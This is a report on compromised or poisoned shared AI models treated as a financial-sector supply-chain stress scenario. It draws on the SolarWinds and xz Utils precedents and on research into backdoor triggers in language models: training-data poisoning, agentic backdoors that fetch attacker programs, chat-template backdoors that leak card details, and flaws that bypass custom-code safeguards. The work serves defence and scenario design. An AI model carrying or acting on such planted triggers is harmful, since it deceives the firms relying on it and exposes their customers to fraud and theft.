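# Compromised or Poisoned Shared AI Models as a Supply-Chain Stress Scenario

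## What a compromised shared model is, and why it differs from an outage

A compromised shared model is an AI model that many organisations use and that someone has deliberately altered to do something its users would never accept, under conditions the attacker chooses. Because the organisations all run the same model or copies of it, one alteration can reach all of them, even if they have nothing else in common. The alteration can have no visible effect for months, so they may rely on the model for a long time before anyone finds out. Security specialists class this as a supply-chain risk, meaning a weakness that enters a firm through something it obtained from someone else.

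Many writers say "poisoned" instead of "compromised". The US standards body NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an attack during a model's training. "Compromised" also covers changes an attacker makes to a finished model and malicious code packaged with the model's files.

### How a firm comes to depend on a model it did not build

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Producing good weights takes data, computing power and specialists that few banks or insurers have, so most use weights that somebody else produced. An invented example shows the usual ways they do this. A developer releases a model that reads incoming documents (loan applications, invoices, medical bills) and marks each one "accept" or "refer to a person". Four firms come to rely on it.

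- Alder Bank uses a hosted service. It sends documents to the provider's computers and gets the marks back, and it never holds the model itself.
- Birch Bank downloads the weights from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where developers publish models, and runs them on its own machines.
- Cedar Insurance uses a fine-tune, a copy of the model that another company has trained further on medical bills.
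- Elm Insurance bought claims-handling software from a vendor that had built the model into its product. Nobody at Elm chose the model, and perhaps nobody there knows about it.

An artifact is any file distributed as a model or alongside one. Artifacts include the weights, adapters (small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing it), configuration files, templates and the code that loads the model. An attacker may need to tamper with only one of these to compromise the model.

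The firms differ a good deal in how much they can see. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from a British company and an Oxford University research centre, lists hosted services and pre-trained models among the "grey zones" where control and accountability are unclear. Alder has little sight of the training data or the systems behind the service. Birch holds the file and can test it, but it also inherits behaviour it does not fully understand. At the workshop behind the paper, 78% of participants said their organisation had a limited or partial view of its own AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the accompanying survey, so the figure deserves little weight by itself. Elm's position is plausible even without the survey, because buyers of ordinary business software seldom ask which model is inside.

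The usual remedy is an AI bill of materials, a record of the models, data and software in an AI system. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, Australian government guidance co-signed by seven foreign agencies, advises organisations to require one from suppliers and to maintain it. If Elm's vendor had provided one, Elm would at least know that it had the model.

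### Backdoor, trigger and scope

Suppose an attacker altered the document-screening model before its release so that it marks any document containing a certain unremarkable phrase "accept", whatever else the document contains. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which someone planted deliberately and which appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition is the trigger. Here it is a phrase, but it could be an image, a date or some later customisation of the model. The compromise vector is the point in production or distribution where the change is introduced.

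The altered model is hard for a defender to detect because it screens every other document as well as it did before. According to NIST, poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, while a backdoor affects only a small set of inputs. If Birch tests the model on 10,000 ordinary documents and none of them contains the phrase, the altered model can score as well as a clean one. Checking the file against the publisher's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, does not help either. NCSC New Zealand points out that such checks confirm only that a file matches its source, and in this example the model was altered before it was published.

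The scope of a compromise includes every firm, system, derived model and past output it has affected, not just the model's customers. In the example, it includes Elm's claims software and, if the backdoor survived the extra training, Cedar's fine-tune. It also includes every document that any of the four firms accepted because of the phrase, and those documents stay accepted after the model is removed.

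### Malware, backdoors and ordinary defects

Three different problems go by the name of a "bad model", and the response to each is different.

*Malware in a model file* attacks the computer that loads the model. Some file formats let a model carry code that runs when someone opens the file, before the model produces any output. NCSC New Zealand describes attackers who add malicious code while packaging a model and then post the file online. It also describes attackers who hide pieces of code among the weights or in the file's metadata, where antivirus software may not look. In both cases the harm comes from the code, and the model itself may still work normally.

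A *backdoor in the model's behaviour* involves no foreign code at all. The weights yield wrong answers when the trigger is present, and the computer does exactly what it should. For this reason file formats that can hold only weights, which the same guidance recommends, close off load-time code and leave a backdoor untouched. Birch could scan the file, find it clean, and be right about the file and wrong about the model. (One file can of course contain both problems.)

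An *ordinary defect* has no attacker behind it. Poor or unrepresentative training data might leave the screening model bad at reading faint scans. NCSC New Zealand's guide lists low-quality data among the risks to the supply chain but marks it "not an intentional attack". A defect can spread as far as a backdoor, because everyone who uses the model shares it, and a fraudster who notices it can exploit it. The developer can correct a defect and say so openly. A backdoor means that somebody had access to the model's production or distribution, so the firm also has to suspect that other artifacts from the same source may be unsafe and that the attacker may be watching how the victims respond.

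At the start of an incident, a firm usually cannot tell a defect from a backdoor, because it has only a handful of documents that the model should have referred to a person, and any model makes some mistakes.

### Seven phases

The course of a compromise divides into seven phases. The table follows them through the example, with the closest equivalent in an outage alongside.

| Phase | The document-screening model | An outage |
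|---|---|---|
| Implant | In January an attacker plants the backdoor | A component breaks, or an attacker breaks it |
| Distribution | Alder starts using the model in March; Cedar, the last of the four firms, starts in September | Users already depend on the service |
| Dormancy | No document contains the phrase, and screening looks normal | Usually short, though a latent fault can wait a long time |
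| Activation | In November a forged invoice with the phrase gets through | The service stops |
| Discovery | The following April an investigator at Cedar notices that several forgeries share a phrase | Staff and customers notice almost at once |
| Scoping | Each firm works out whether it has the model, in what form, and which decisions it touched | Firms whose systems have stopped know that they are victims |
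| Recovery | Firms replace the model and recheck what it accepted | Firms restore the service and clear the backlog |

Real cases may not follow this order. A researcher might discover a backdoor before anyone has used it, distribution can continue throughout the dormant period, and firms will have to start containing the damage while they are still scoping it.

Dormancy is the time between the backdoor's insertion and its first activation, which in the example is the ten months from January to November. Dwell time runs from when a firm starts using the model to when the model is found to be compromised, so it differs from firm to firm. It is thirteen months for Alder and seven for Cedar. The forgeries got through only in the last five months. But until the firms know the trigger and when it was first used, they have no grounds for limiting their search to those five months, and each has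 to treat everything from its whole dwell time as suspect.

### What an outage tells its victims

By comparison, *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank*, a Cabinet Office entry in the British government's register of national risks, describes a two-day partial outage after a large bank's critical technology becomes inoperable. Engineers may need time to find the root cause, but the bank knows when the trouble began and which systems have stopped, and customers notice the outage themselves.

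Outages can also be widespread, and a firm may not learn until the day of the outage that it depended on a distant supplier. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes a test of this kind, which the Bank launched in April 2026 and which involves disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties. In an outage, however, the firm learns of its dependence because its own service fails, whereas Elm's claims software keeps working.

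This makes recovery time harder to measure. For its first cyber stress test, the Danish financial supervisor asked firms to set out, step by step, how they would restore normal operations after an extensive disruption and how long it would take. Recovery time is a good measure when there is an agreed starting point, but Alder's would differ depending on whether the count started in January, March, November or April.

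The closest published stress scenario involves corrupted data. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a Bank of England exercise in which an attacker, helped by an insider, changed payee details at two firms simultaneously to redirect payments. The systems kept running but the records were wrong, which is much closer to a compromised model than a power cut is. One aim was to explore how quickly firms could identify the nature of the disruption.

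The 2022 scenario still differs from a compromised shared model in two ways. First, the attack in the scenario had already been detected and confirmed, so the players did not go through months in which everything seemed normal. Second, wrong payee details can be checked against correct ones. Breeden and Mackinnon urge firms to prepare to obtain clean data, much of which payment system operators could supply. No such clean copy exists for a screening decision. If the model wrongly accepted an invoice in December, no institution has a record of the correct decision because nobody ever made it, so somebody has to read the invoice again.

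The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants payments made on the day they are due, but it had already acknowledged that in some disruptions, trying to recover by that deadline could do more harm than missing it. The 2022 test reinforced that view. A firm with a suspect model faces a similar problem, because restoring service quickly may mean switching the same model back on.

### Stress scenarios, tabletop exercises and red-team tests

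In banking, "stress test" originally meant a calculation of whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* page still describes the purpose as finding out whether firms are prepared for the worst. Supervisors have since applied the idea to operations. This report uses the definition in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026), which says that a stress test assumes a firm's preventive measures have failed and examines how the firm responds and recovers. A stress scenario is the hypothetical situation that the test sets out.

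In a red-team test, specialists simulate an attack on live systems to find weaknesses that a real attacker could exploit. At Birch, a red team would try to get an altered model past the bank's checks. A stress scenario would start with the altered model already in use and examine questions that even a perfect red-team result would leave unanswered: who at Birch has the authority to switch the model off, what would do the screening instead, and which of last year's loans should be reviewed.

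In a tabletop exercise, people with real responsibilities sit together and talk through what they would do, while a control team that knows the hidden facts feeds them new information in pieces called injects. A stress scenario can take this form, and Baudino notes that cyber stress tests lend themselves to it. A scenario can also run in writing over a longer period. The ESRB, which monitors risks to the European Union's whole financial system, suggests in *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023) that firms might answer a questionnaire or write a structured report. A tabletop shows how people decide without the time to look things up that a written exercise gives them.

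Baudino observes that cyber stress tests have no single measure of impact and are typically not pass/fail. They are also relatively new. In 2024, the ECB, the euro area's central bank, announced that it would test how 109 banks respond to and recover from a successful cyberattack, a step it later described as a significant innovation (ECB, 2025).

In a compromised-model scenario, players need evidence about the cause, even if it is incomplete, because the right response depends on whether the trouble is malware, a backdoor or a defect. They do not need to know how an attacker built the malware or backdoor. The ESRB recommends that a scenario concentrate on the impact and on firms' responses, and leave out the technical detail of the cause. That advice works when all payments have stopped, since firms would do much the same whatever had stopped them, but it needs adjusting for a compromised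 model.

### Severe but plausible, without a forecast

British rules already require scenarios of this general type. The *Scenario Testing* chapter of the PRA, which supervises Britain's banks and insurers, requires a firm to test regularly whether it can keep its important services within set limits of disruption in a "severe but plausible" event. The firm must choose circumstances that vary in nature, severity and duration.

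The phrase does not require an estimate of likelihood, because the test assumes the event has already happened. Its findings hold whether the chance of the event was one in ten or one in a thousand. If Elm cannot find out which model its software contains, for example, that is true however likely the event was. There would also be little evidence for a forecast of dormant backdoors in shared models, since a backdoor that nobody has noticed does not appear in the statistics. The 2022 payments scenario also used no threat intelligence.

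A board cannot use a scenario without a probability to decide how much to spend on this danger relative to others. Directors could also disagree about whether almost any scenario is "plausible". The Investment Association (2024), the trade body for British fund managers, found that its members interpreted the phrase differently and complained that it had no detailed definition.

Precedent is the most useful check on both. In its guidance on setting scenarios, the PRA suggests that firms look at previous incidents and near misses, including those in other sectors and countries. A French exercise in 2025 dealt with a compromised AI model, and the SolarWinds compromise and the xz Utils backdoor are close parallels from ordinary software.

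## SolarWinds and the xz Utils backdoor as precedents

Intruders at SolarWinds altered a commercial product inside the company that made it. The xz Utils attacker spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of a free product. The two cases give a scenario writer real dates and numbers, and they show how investigators found and removed the malicious code. Much of that work would be harder with a compromised AI model.

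### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2021

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software, widely used by the US government, monitors networks and manages the devices on them. Intruders had entered the company's network by January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds still could not say how they got in when it published *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, about five months after the attack was discovered. It gave three likely explanations, including a targeted phishing message.

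In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion. On 20 February 2020 they began inserting the real backdoor, which investigators later named SUNBURST. They added it in the build system, the automated tools that turn source code into a finished product. They left the source code itself unchanged, so a SolarWinds programmer who read all of it would not have found the backdoor.

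SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by FireEye, the security firm that exposed the campaign, dates the signature on one altered file to 24 March 2020. The signature was genuine because SolarWinds had produced the file. Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, six months before anyone told the company about it.

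The backdoor did nothing on a customer's machine for up to two weeks. It then sent the attackers information about the machine, disguised as normal Orion traffic, and they decided whether to go further. When they did, they preferred to switch to stolen but legitimate credentials, so uninstalling Orion would not have removed their access. They also routinely removed their tools afterwards.

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* traces the discovery to November 2020, when FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems. SolarWinds learned on 12 December that its product was compromised. The next day, FireEye published its findings, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal bodies to disconnect or power down machines running the affected versions.

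SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, mentions two earlier customer complaints that the company thought, in hindsight, might be related to the attack. SolarWinds had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none found the cause. The post dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and within a few months the company had moved that date back to the start of 2019.

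### From 18,000 recipients to fewer than 100 victims

SolarWinds said in a regulatory filing of 14 December 2020 that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an affected version (Krebs on Security, 2020). Some news reports treated 18,000 as the number of organisations hacked.

SolarWinds later explained why that was wrong. The figure came from download records, but some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. For the rest, SolarWinds checked a sample of DNS data (records of computers looking up each other's addresses) and found that very few had any activity with the attackers' server. It estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, roughly one for every 180 downloads.

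The government's figure was close to SolarWinds' own estimate, which the company had extrapolated from a sample and had an obvious interest in keeping low. A national security official counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies as compromised at a White House briefing on 17 February 2021 (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2021).

A list of SolarWinds Orion users was a poor guide to the scope of the compromise, because most of the organisations on it were never exploited and some possible victims were missing from it. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert updated in January 2021, describes investigations of similar intrusions at organisations that did not use Orion, or had it but showed no sign that it had been exploited.

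A low count is also a poor measure of the harm. The attackers chose targets of high intelligence value, including technology companies whose own products could be used for further intrusions. The thousands of organisations that downloaded the update but escaped had to look for evidence to find out that they had. Not all of them had kept that evidence. GAO found that federal agencies had preserved data to varying degrees, which limited what investigators could collect.

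### xz Utils, 2021 to 2024

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis which found that nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, depended on it. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public messages and code. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. Between April and June 2022 other correspondents, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and limited time. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Jia Tan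 could change the code directly.

Most of what Jia Tan did was useful. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analysed the project's 1,020 recorded code changes, along with its messages and other activity. Documentation and translation made up the largest part of Jia Tan's contribution, and only eight changes were malicious. A background check based on the quality of the work would have been favourable for two years. (Some of the paper's dates differ from those in the *Timeline*. For instance, the paper puts Jia Tan's first release in December 2022, while the *Timeline* puts it in March 2023.)

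According to the *Timeline*, Jia Tan added malicious code to the project on 23 February 2024, hidden in sample files for testing the compression tools. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release package included a script, absent from the public source code, that put the hidden code into the finished program. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March and fixed errors the backdoor had caused. On affected systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key into the machine through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), the flaw received a severity rating of 10.0, the maximum.

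Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the public warning he posted on 29 March, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the altered software and 0.299 seconds without it. He had first suspected that only Debian's copy was compromised. He also wrote that he was not a security researcher.

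By then the altered software was in Debian's testing version and the trial release of Fedora 40, another version of Linux. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1 on 28 March, the same day Freund privately alerted Debian. Przymus and Durieux conclude that the attacker timed the release for upcoming versions of Debian and Red Hat's commercial Linux, which companies run on their servers. As far as they know, nobody used the backdoor.

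Freund may not have been the only protection for all those servers. On 5 March the developers of systemd, the component through which the backdoor reached SSH, had accepted a change that would apparently have defeated the attack. They were reducing their software's dependencies and did not know about the backdoor. Even if Freund had ignored the delay, the change might have protected future versions of Linux, though perhaps not those already in preparation.

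Debian went back to an older version the same day. It later stopped producing new packages while it rebuilt the machines that made them. Collin had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work, and clean releases came out on 29 May, two months after the warning.

### What a scenario writer can use

A scenario should let the compromised product pass its signature check, because the signatures were valid in both the SolarWinds and xz Utils cases. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the two malicious packages. In an exercise, the publisher of the document-screening model could truthfully tell Birch Bank that its copy is authentic, and the players would have to decide how much that should reassure them.

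The SolarWinds figures are a reason to distinguish firms that have the product from firms that were attacked through it. All four firms in the invented example have some version of the model, but the forger may have sent invoices only to Cedar Insurance. Alder Bank might then search its records, find no forgeries and still not know whether the attacker sent it none or its search missed them. The control team needs to decide in advance which firms received forgeries, and the players should have to investigate to find out, though a firm that deleted its old documents might never be able to.

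In the exercise, discovery should not depend on the firms' own model tests. FireEye found the SolarWinds compromise while investigating a breach of its own network, and Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating slow logins. An investigator at another company could make the discovery in the exercise. The exercise could also include an early complaint that competent people examine and close, as happened at SolarWinds. Two cases are too few to show that such compromises are usually found by luck.

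Finally, the first estimate of scope can be too narrow or too broad. SolarWinds had to revise the start of its compromise to an earlier date. With xz Utils, some early advice was broader than the later facts supported. Thirty-seven minutes after Freund's warning, Liguori (2024) replied on the same mailing list, advising against trusting even older packages from the project's website, assuming the attacker could have replaced them. Collin later stated that only he had access to the main site and that he had made every package bearing his signature. Liguori's advice was still reasonable that first morning, because nobody could yet rule out that packages had been replaced.

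### Where weights differ from software

Freund could trace the delay to the code that caused it and work out which function that code replaced. His warning included a script, written by someone else, for detecting vulnerable machines. Investigators could do this because even a well-hidden backdoor in a program is a list of instructions. A model can have billions of numerical weights, and no single weight stands for an instruction such as "accept any document containing this phrase". Comparing the altered weights with a clean copy would show that they differ but not why, because legitimate further training also changes the weights.

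All of a model's weights are hard to review, and part of xz Utils had the same weakness. The project had long explained in its notes that many of its test files were made by hand and had no better "source code" than the files themselves. Jia Tan hid the malicious code among these files, which nobody would review carefully.

Rebuilding from source is also much less useful for a model. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to alter all three in the same way. Training the same large model twice usually produces different weights even without tampering, because training involves random choices and computers differ slightly in how they do the arithmetic, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Birch could seldom retrain the model anyway, since it would need the publisher's training data and a great deal of computing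 power.

A compromised model also has no equivalent of removing eight bad changes. A firm can go back to an earlier version of the model, as Debian did with xz Utils, but only if someone can establish that this version predates the tampering. Every customer with a given Orion update had the same file, so FireEye could publish signatures for all of them to search for. Users of a model, however, often alter it. Cedar's fine-tune has different weights from Birch's copy, so a fingerprint of one will not match the other even if both contain the backdoor.

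Both software backdoors also had detectable side effects, which a backdoor in a model need not have. The xz backdoor slowed each login. SUNBURST had to contact the attackers, and SolarWinds later used traces of that contact to estimate the number of victims. The screening model does much the same arithmetic whether or not the phrase is present, and it needs no unusual network traffic because the attacker learns that the backdoor worked when the forged invoice is paid. The firms could count victims only by going through the documents they had kept, so giving players an early, reliable figure like "fewer than 100" would make their task unrealistically easy.

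Only the holder of a secret key could use the xz backdoor, whereas anyone who learned the trigger phrase could exploit the screening model. Publishing the phrase to help firms search for forgeries might therefore also lead to new ones.

### Build systems, accounts and maintainers

The analogy is much closer for everything that surrounds the weights. Like SolarWinds, a model's developer has storage, automated publishing systems and staff accounts. An intruder with the kind of access SolarWinds' attackers had could replace the finished weights before publication, and the developer would sign the replacement in good faith. A similar defence also applies, since the developer can record a checksum when training ends and compare it with that of the file about to be published. This doesn't require repeating the training, but it would miss anything that went wrong during training. Load-time code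 is ordinary software, so developers can review and rebuild it like any other.

People remain as exposed as before. In April 2024, a few weeks after Freund's warning, an alert circulated by Openwall (2024) described emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects. The senders, using various names, wanted the foundation to make them maintainers of a popular project despite their little prior involvement in it. The same approach could work on a volunteer who maintains a popular adapter.

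*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that no single maintainer should be able to approve a release alone. That would make an attack like Jia Tan's harder, but a second reviewer can miss things even in readable code. One of the sabotaged changes to xz Utils, a deliberate typo that disabled a security feature, lists Collin as its committer, and the *Timeline* says he most likely overlooked the typo. A second reviewer of new model weights would have an even harder task, because weights contain no readable code in which to spot such an error.

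## Where a shared model can be compromised

Many parties handle a model before a bank uses it, and an attacker could alter it at almost any point. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) names several possible sources of compromise: the developer, anyone who fine-tunes or compresses the model, the author of an adapter, the maintainer of a software package, the service that distributes the files, and outsiders who plant text in the training data. Matsuoka rejects a model's country of origin as evidence for or against a backdoor.

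Much of what a firm has to do after discovering a compromised model depends on how the model was compromised. That determines who else has the altered model, whether checking the file could have caught the change, whether an earlier version is safe, and how much work removal takes.

### What model signing proves

A matching checksum (hash) shows only that Birch Bank has the file the publisher listed. A signature also ties the hash to the publisher's identity, so an attacker cannot simply replace both the file and the listed hash.

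Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes one way to sign a model. The company's training system obtains a certificate that is tied to the identity of a person or an automated process and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a log, where the company can see any model signed in its name. This makes it hard for a rogue employee to publish a model secretly, if someone at the company checks the log. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, has released a tool that signs models of any size and format.

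A signature can reveal only changes made to a model after signing. It therefore can't confirm that the model is exactly what its creators intended, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* claims. SolarWinds' altered software, for example, carried a genuine signature because it was altered before signing.

Google (2023) warned that signing "cannot answer every question" a user has about a model. It proposed adding build provenance, a signed record of how a file was produced and from what inputs. An investigator could use this record to find out which data and software went into a model. The record still would not show how the model behaves, because it would list a poisoned web page like any other input. When OpenSSF announced its format for model signatures, the format did not yet include training-data sources.

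### Poisoned training data

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore try to plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects, without breaking into the developer's systems. Earlier research had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as models grow.

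In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

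The researchers tested a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic's account of the study, gibberish is easy to measure and, unlike many other hidden behaviours, appears without further training. The team gave the models 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the results. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. To poison 0.1% of that data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

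Anthropic points out that the attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's data, rather than the number of documents needed. The study also leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough for models with more than 13 billion weights, or for complex behaviour such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards, which earlier research had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers normally do before release. A scenario should therefore not present 250 documents as enough to make a bank's model accept forged invoices.

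In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then trained each one further on clean data to turn it into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, a compromised agent could run a command that fetched and started the attacker's program. Because that program sat on the attacker's server, the attacker could change its effects at any time after the model's release.

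With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. The team gave the largest model 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once. The agent did so on 92.7% of requests when the trigger was ordinary text from the user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was an odd string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on standard tests of ability.

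That 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents the success rate was 1.4%, but this came from a single run with the weaker trigger, and another run with more poisoned documents had an even lower rate. Hu and colleagues have shown that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, but the version that worked reliably needed far more documents than the gibberish attack did. Larger models were easier to compromise in their experiments. It is unknown whether this trend continues in commercial models, which are much larger.

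Everyone who uses a model trained on poisoned text may inherit the backdoor, and so may users of other models whose developers collected the same pages. The hash and signature will be valid. An earlier version is safe only if its training data predates the poisoned text, and the developer's next model could have the same backdoor if it reuses the data. To remove the cause, the developer has to find the poisoned documents and retrain without them, which is slow and expensive for a large model, so most firms would switch to a model with a different history. NCSC New Zealand suggests comparing models trained on different datasets, because a poisoned one may give noticeably different results, at least if the test documents include the trigger.

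### An insider or intruder at the developer

An attacker inside the developer's systems can change the training data directly, without relying on a crawler to collect a poisoned web page. The attacker can also interfere with the training or replace the finished weights. Matsuoka notes that the developer also controls the testing and the records of a model's origin, so someone there could corrupt that evidence along with the model.

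*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists preventing a rollback to an earlier version among the things an insider might do. In a scenario, the developer of the screening model could promise its customers last year's version and then find that somebody has deleted or altered the stored copy.

All four firms in the invented example could inherit this kind of compromise, whether they use the hosted service, the download, the fine-tune or the vendor's product. Customers would see nothing wrong, but the developer's staff might notice that the model's hash doesn't match the one recorded at the end of training, or that there was a training run nobody remembers ordering. Natanzi and Tang recommend audit logs and separation of duties, meaning no one person controls a whole process.

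An earlier version of the model is safe only if it predates the attacker's access, and the first estimate of that date may be wrong, as it was at SolarWinds. The developer also has to remove the attacker from its network before publishing clean weights, or the attacker could alter the replacement too.

### Fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies

After a model's release, other people change it. Some fine-tune it or publish adapters for it. Others compress it by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper machines. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically release only the full-precision weights and that the compressed files people run come largely from third parties. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the usual format for compressed models.

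An attacker who alters one of these copies affects only the people who use it and whatever they build from it. If the screening model was compromised at the company that fine-tuned it on medical bills, Cedar Insurance has a compromised model, but Alder Bank and Birch do not.

That company might itself be innocent, because training examples often come from outside contractors, who could poison them. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage, training a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A firm therefore cannot count on good data to dilute a bad contractor's work, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning web data.

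Hashes are little help in detecting whether someone has tampered with a compressed copy of a model. Compression itself changes the hash, so a mismatch with the original isn't evidence of tampering, and a match with the uploader's own hash shows only that the file downloaded correctly. Sharif proposes signed records that would tie each compressed copy to its original and limit how far the two may differ, but the proposal is an individual's draft, not an agreed standard. A firm that wants more certainty now can compress the developer's weights itself.

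If a fine-tune is compromised, the original model remains safe, but earlier releases of the same fine-tune may not be. To replace the fine-tune, someone has to retrain the original model on data they have checked. An adapter is the easiest component to remove, because deleting its file leaves the underlying weights unchanged, unless someone has merged the adapter into them.

### Altered templates around clean weights

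A model can have a backdoor even if its weights are exactly as the developer made them, because the backdoor can be in the chat template. This is a small program that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the layout the model expects, and it runs every time someone uses the model. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the template. Someone who alters the template can add hidden instructions that reach the model only when a trigger appears.

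Fogel and colleagues, from the security company Pillar Security and Fujitsu's research arm, first published their tests of this in February 2026. They ran 18 models from seven families with the original template and with an altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase, using 500 questions in each of the four conditions. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. With only one of them, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One model, for instance, answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

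The researchers repeated the test with three of the models on four common programs for running models and got similar results, so a firm gains no protection by switching programs. They also altered the template behind a shopping agent. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the order as usual. That is a very small sample, and on a larger set of agent tasks the attack's success rate ranged from 19% to 69%, depending on the model.

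Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, where a completed security scan raised no warning, and later took them down. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and the altered template contained neither. Before publication, the team reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. At the time of writing, neither had committed to a fix.

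A template is readable text, so defenders can compare it line by line with the one the developer published, and any added instruction will show up. Firms often customise templates for good reasons, however, so someone has to judge each difference. Once defenders have found the malicious change, they can restore the developer's template and keep the weights. They still need to check the answers the model gave while the altered template was in use.

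### Loading code and the diffusers flaws

Some models need custom code to run. Hugging Face's diffusers library, a free package for running models that generate images, video and audio, is supposed to block such code until the user explicitly allows it. In 2026 researchers found several ways past this safeguard.

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced all of the flaws to one design error. The library checked a model for custom code at one step and loaded the code at a later one, so it could load code it had never checked. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), a security advisory on one group of the flaws, confirms that code could run even when the user had explicitly withheld permission. Of the three entries for these flaws in the public register of software flaws, two score 8.8 out of 10 for severity and the third scores 7.5. In one case the model worked normally after running the attacker's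 code, and the only visible sign was an extra file.

Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran told Hugging Face about two of the flaws on 19 March. The corrected version, 0.38.0, came out about six weeks later, on 30 April by their account and on 1 May according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Users download the library about seven million times a month, which gives an idea of how many machines might have been exposed, but Zaban and Shani do not report any attack that used the flaws. They found a similar problem in transformers, Hugging Face's package for text models, which could run changed code after the user had approved an older version.

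One of the flaws would have affected only people who downloaded a model during the brief moment when an attacker had altered it. Two banks could have downloaded the same model on the same afternoon, and only one would have been compromised. To tell which, they would need a record of the exact version each downloaded. Zaban and Shani advise pinning a revision, which means setting the software to fetch the same version every time.

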